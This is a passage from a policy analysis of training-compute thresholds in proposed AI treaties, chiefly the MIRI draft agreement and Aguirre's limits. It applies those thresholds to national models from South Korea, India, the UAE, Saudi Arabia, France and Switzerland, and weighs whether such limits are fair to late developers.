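| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Lowest tier: model and incident reports | A higher tier if the fund's companies together have spent enough on AI | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
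| MONITOR Act | Threshold not found; if covered, approval before release | Same | Not found |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Threshold not found; if covered, government testing and safety standards | Same | Not found |

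## Proposed treaties with lower limits, and the objection from late developers

No known international agreement in force sets a training-compute threshold. Such thresholds appear only in national, state and EU law and in draft treaties by researchers. The drafts still matter to national programs because the strictest would ban training runs as large as those South Korean, Emirati and Swiss developers have already completed.

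### What countries and companies have signed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and match their measures to how severe and likely the harm is. The EU and Switzerland have signed it. The treaty contains no compute threshold, so these duties do not depend on the size of a training run.

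At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Among the signers, TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Mistral from France. The three teams still in South Korea's model contest had not signed. The signers promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and can define them by what a model can do, so the Technology Innovation Institute could keep its promise and still train a model of any size.

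Thresholds were due at a later summit in France, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. President Macron's Paris Call of November 2026 still has none. Its signers promise common evaluation methods, incident reports and ways to shut models down. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies. France is the only state on the list among the six countries covered here, and Mistral is the only company from any of them. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power.

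The UAE's foreign minister did sign an earlier appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to consider an institution to bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds", which would depend on test results instead of FLOP.

### The draft with the lowest limits

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much stricter. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from advancing until researchers could make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as one example of how governments could prohibit superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist yet.

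The text confirms the two limits usually reported and adds a third:

- Training above 10^24 FLOP is prohibited.
- Post-training above 10^23 FLOP is prohibited. This includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Training above 10^22 FLOP but below those limits needs approval and monitoring.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP because they don't expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with current algorithms. This limit also leaves a margin for better algorithms, which they estimate divide the compute needed for a given ability by three each year. It is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training with 10^22 FLOP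 takes about a week on 16 H100s, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross that limit by accident.

Monitoring would cover a training run the size of the one for Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Before such a run, Sarvam would have to give the coalition's technical body its code, an estimate of the compute and supervised access to all its data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would visit the data center and check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. Sarvam could start only after both sides approved in writing. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the model, or order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

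To make secret training difficult, members would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days and open it to inspection. A group that hid 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Owners could keep their declared chips, but inspectors might install cameras, measure power use or rerun some of the work to check what the owners had reported. Where these checks weren't good enough, the chips would have to stay off. India's national pool and the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus would come under these rules.

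The head of the technical body could change the compute limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them.

Countries that stayed out would have trouble buying AI chips, because members would by default refuse to sell to them. Members could also act against a country they believed was working toward superintelligence. They would normally start with sanctions, but as a last resort could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centers. The draft treats unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. If Switzerland stayed out and its universities repeated the Apertus 70B run, members could legally treat the run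 as an attempt to build superintelligence, although any response would have to be necessary and proportionate.

A member would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large clusters, so withdrawal would not restore its freedom to train large models. The UAE, for example, would have to hand over or disable Stargate.

### National models under the draft

The table applies the limits to the 32 national models with compute estimates in the sections above, as if the agreement had been in force when developers trained them.

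| Country | Prohibited | Monitored |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A.X K1, A.X K2, Solar Open, Solar Open 2, K-EXAONE, K-EXAONE 2.0 | Motif 3 |
| India | None | Sarvam 7B, 30B, 70B and 105B; Param-1; Param 2 |
| UAE | Falcon 180B, Falcon-H1 34B, K2-V2, K2-Horizon 32B and 375B | First K2, K2-Horizon 36B |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM 34B, ALLaM 70B, Metabrain | ALLaM 7B (both versions), ALLaM 13B |
| France | Mistral Large, Large 2, Large 3 and Large 4 | None |
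| Switzerland | Apertus 70B | Apertus 8B |

The draft would have prohibited 19 of the 32 and required monitoring for the other 13. A few are too close to the limit to classify with confidence. Solar Open 2 and ALLaM 34B are about 10 percent above 10^24, and Motif 3 is 1 percent below it.

ALLaM 70B is on the prohibited list because of the separate limit on post-training. The Saudi data authority adapted it from Llama 2 with about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, two and a half times what the draft allows. The adapted 13-billion-parameter version, at 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, is just under the limit. A dense model with 70 billion parameters would reach the limit after about 240 billion tokens. That is enough for ordinary fine-tuning, but the Saudi team used 600 billion to teach its model Arabic.

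The agreement would not withdraw existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall published parameters, so people could keep using Apertus and A.X K2 and fine-tune them up to the limit. But the agreement would severely affect plans for larger models. Sarvam's trillion-parameter model, at an estimated 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would be about seven times the limit, and South Korea's frontier program would lose its purpose.

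### A limit a thousand times higher

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggests a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP and registration of those above 10^25. In his example, the American government would start by asking companies to stop runs above the higher limit if the companies were based in the United States, did business there or used chips made there.

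No known national model used close to enough training compute to fall under that ban. The registration limit would probably cover Mistral Large 2 and Large 4 if Mistral operated in the United States. The first Mistral Large and Metabrain are too close to the limit to tell.

Aguirre's method of counting compute could require more models to be registered. When a model learns from a larger one's output, he adds the larger model's training compute to the total. K2-V2 was trained with about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on solutions generated by Chinese and American models. If one of those models had used as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, K2-V2's total would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and it would need registration. The EU does not count the compute used to train such "parent" models.

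He also proposes a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model. Stargate UAE's first phase has an estimated peak of twice that, so running a single model across the whole Abu Dhabi site could exceed the limit even if no one trained a model there.

The other two numerical proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban training above 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. The lower limit would have stopped Mistral Large 4, but probably none of the Korean, Indian or Swiss models.

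### Whether the limits lock in today's leaders

Late developers have objected to this kind of treaty before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which Scher and colleagues modeled parts of their draft, allows five countries to keep their nuclear weapons and prohibits its other members from acquiring them. India refused to join. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister later that year, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

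The September 2026 appeal, whose signers include the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, raises a related concern by asking for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Because the signers were asking for controls, this is a condition on a treaty rather than a rejection of one.

The MIRI draft would be hard to defend against the objection from late developers. American companies could keep running and selling models that took roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, but Sarvam could train nothing above 10^24 FLOP, only about a third more than its 105-billion-parameter model used. The present gap in training compute, which is more than a thousandfold, would remain for as long as the agreement lasted.

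A late developer could normally hope to close some of that gap with better methods, but the draft restricts those too. It bans or controls research that would make training general models much more efficient. Its approved list covers architectures, data selection and how a model divides text into tokens. The Saudi team's Arabic vocabulary cut the tokens needed for the same text by about three quarters. Under the draft, it would have needed approval unless it was already on the list, as would Upstage's new architecture for Solar Open 2.

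A lower limit could also help late developers. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about $1.1 million at April 2026 chip prices, and Sarvam's 4,096 H100s could finish one in a week. If the agreement held, American companies and Sarvam would be allowed to train new models of the same size, and a large chip budget would no longer be much of an advantage. National programs would then be level with the leaders in new training, but their models would still be far behind the old ones that the leaders were allowed to keep.

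### Whether compliance costs weigh more on small developers

A treaty can also be unfair to a developer whose training it allows. This concern applies more directly to the six Indian models, which are all below the ban's compute limit. Mistral's large models are above the limit, so help with paperwork would not make them legal.

Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP, where the compute for a run costs about $11,000. If preparing the documents and receiving the inspectors costs a developer $100,000, that is nine times the cost of the smallest monitored run and 9 percent of the cost of the largest. A large company could also spread the cost of its lawyers and compliance staff over dozens of runs, while BharatGen might do two or three a year.

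Delay could cost Sarvam more than the paperwork would. At ₹140 per chip per hour, leaving its 4,096 H100s idle for a week while it waited for inspectors would cost ₹9.6 crore, or about $1.1 million. Pre-training its 105-billion-parameter model would have cost about ₹7.2 crore at the same price. Sarvam could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers in the meantime, but two foreign governments would still decide when the inspectors came.

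The draft partly answers this objection by having members of the Executive Council fund the coalition's regular budget. India would not have to fund the technical body, but Sarvam would still have to pay its own staff and cover the cost of any delay.

Raising the monitoring threshold to 10^23 FLOP would free only four of the 32 models from monitoring, or five if Param 2 is at the low end of its estimated range. Simpler checks for runs below 10^24 FLOP would help more, such as approval by one coalition inspector within a fixed number of days. But the United States and China might not trust such checks, which is why Scher and colleagues gave each of them its own inspectors.

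### Do the limits bind the leaders first?

Supporters can reply that the leading companies have the most to lose. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. An American company that repeated a run of 10^27 FLOP would exceed the limit by a factor of a thousand, and investments in still larger data centers would lose much of their value.

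A limit of 10^24 would bind developers in South Korea, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, France and Switzerland on the same day as the leaders, because all of these countries have trained models above it. Of the six countries, only India could continue at its present scale.

The reply works much better for a limit of 10^27, which the leading models have already reached. Mistral would need 40 to 100 times the training compute of Mistral Large 4 to reach that limit. On a constant budget, with chips improving at the recent rate, this would take 9 to 12 years. SK Telecom would need about 16 years, starting from A.X K2. A treaty at that level would leave late developers plenty of room to grow, but it would also allow much more of the training that worries Scher and colleagues.

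### Shared access and exemptions

Another reply is that countries could share the benefits of AI without each training its own large model. Under the MIRI draft, members could keep buying chips, with approval as the default, and use them to run existing models. A government that mainly wants a good Arabic or Hindi chatbot would lose fairly little. It could adapt an existing model, as the Jais 3 team did. The post-training limit would allow it to train a model with 32 billion parameters on about 520 billion more tokens.

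Countries that want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers would lose more. The draft lets them use open-weight models, but it does not require an American or Chinese company to share its strongest closed model. When the technical body tests a model, other members get access only if the owner agrees. India could therefore give up its trillion-parameter model and still have to accept whatever price and conditions a foreign company set.

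A jointly owned model would address that problem better. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) describes a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and researchers at several institutions for countries to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent. The institutions it names are all in Canada or Europe, so India and the Gulf states would need a reason to believe they would share control as well as contributing money and chips. Pooled chips would also be of little use for training under the MIRI limits, since Sarvam alone already has enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a week and the partners would need permission for a larger run.

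The draft has no exception for countries that started late. It does allow exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses that the technical body considers safe. Some of these could go above 10^24 FLOP.

Negotiators could add a temporary exemption for late developers. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. A similar rule might let countries without a model above 10^25 FLOP train models using up to that much compute for a few years. This would cover new models the size of Apertus 70B or K2-V2, as well as Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model.

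An exemption for late developers would have to depend on who develops the model rather than where the chips are. Otherwise, an American company could avoid the limit by training in Abu Dhabi, where the first phase of Stargate UAE could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a day and a half. Negotiators would also have to decide who counts as late. The UAE trained Falcon 180B in 2023 and has far more money for AI than most late developers, which makes it hard to compare with India.

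The ozone comparison is also limited because damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually, so a few years of extra emissions from poorer countries were tolerable. If a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, one exempt training run might be enough to produce it.

### A risk that falls on everyone

The most serious reply to the late developers' objection is that if an AI system caused human extinction, people in India and Kenya would die too, even though their countries had no part in building it. A late developer may therefore gain more from a ban than it loses, especially if it had little chance of catching up. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the costs, and many people who doubt their estimate would agree that a much smaller chance matters.

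The national programs' results give some support to a low limit. A.X K2, for example, far outperformed A.X K1 without more training compute. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is slightly more than the highest estimate of Mistral Large 4's training compute. Exempting small developers from a treaty would become riskier over time unless that progress stopped.

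Banning the training of another A.X K2 is harder to justify while much stronger models keep running. Scher and colleagues defend letting existing models run, arguing that the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through ordinary use. They also warn that once a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. The leading models have since become far more capable, so a treaty negotiated now would probably need limits on running them. Those limits would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, which would make the agreement fairer to everyone else.

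When a danger threatens every country, every country has a reason to want a say, but the proposed Executive Council would not give them all one. Scher and colleagues would let the council admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development. South Korea has a good claim because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the specialized memory that AI chips need. India has no comparable influence over the chip supply, although all six of its models would have needed written approval from Washington and Beijing.
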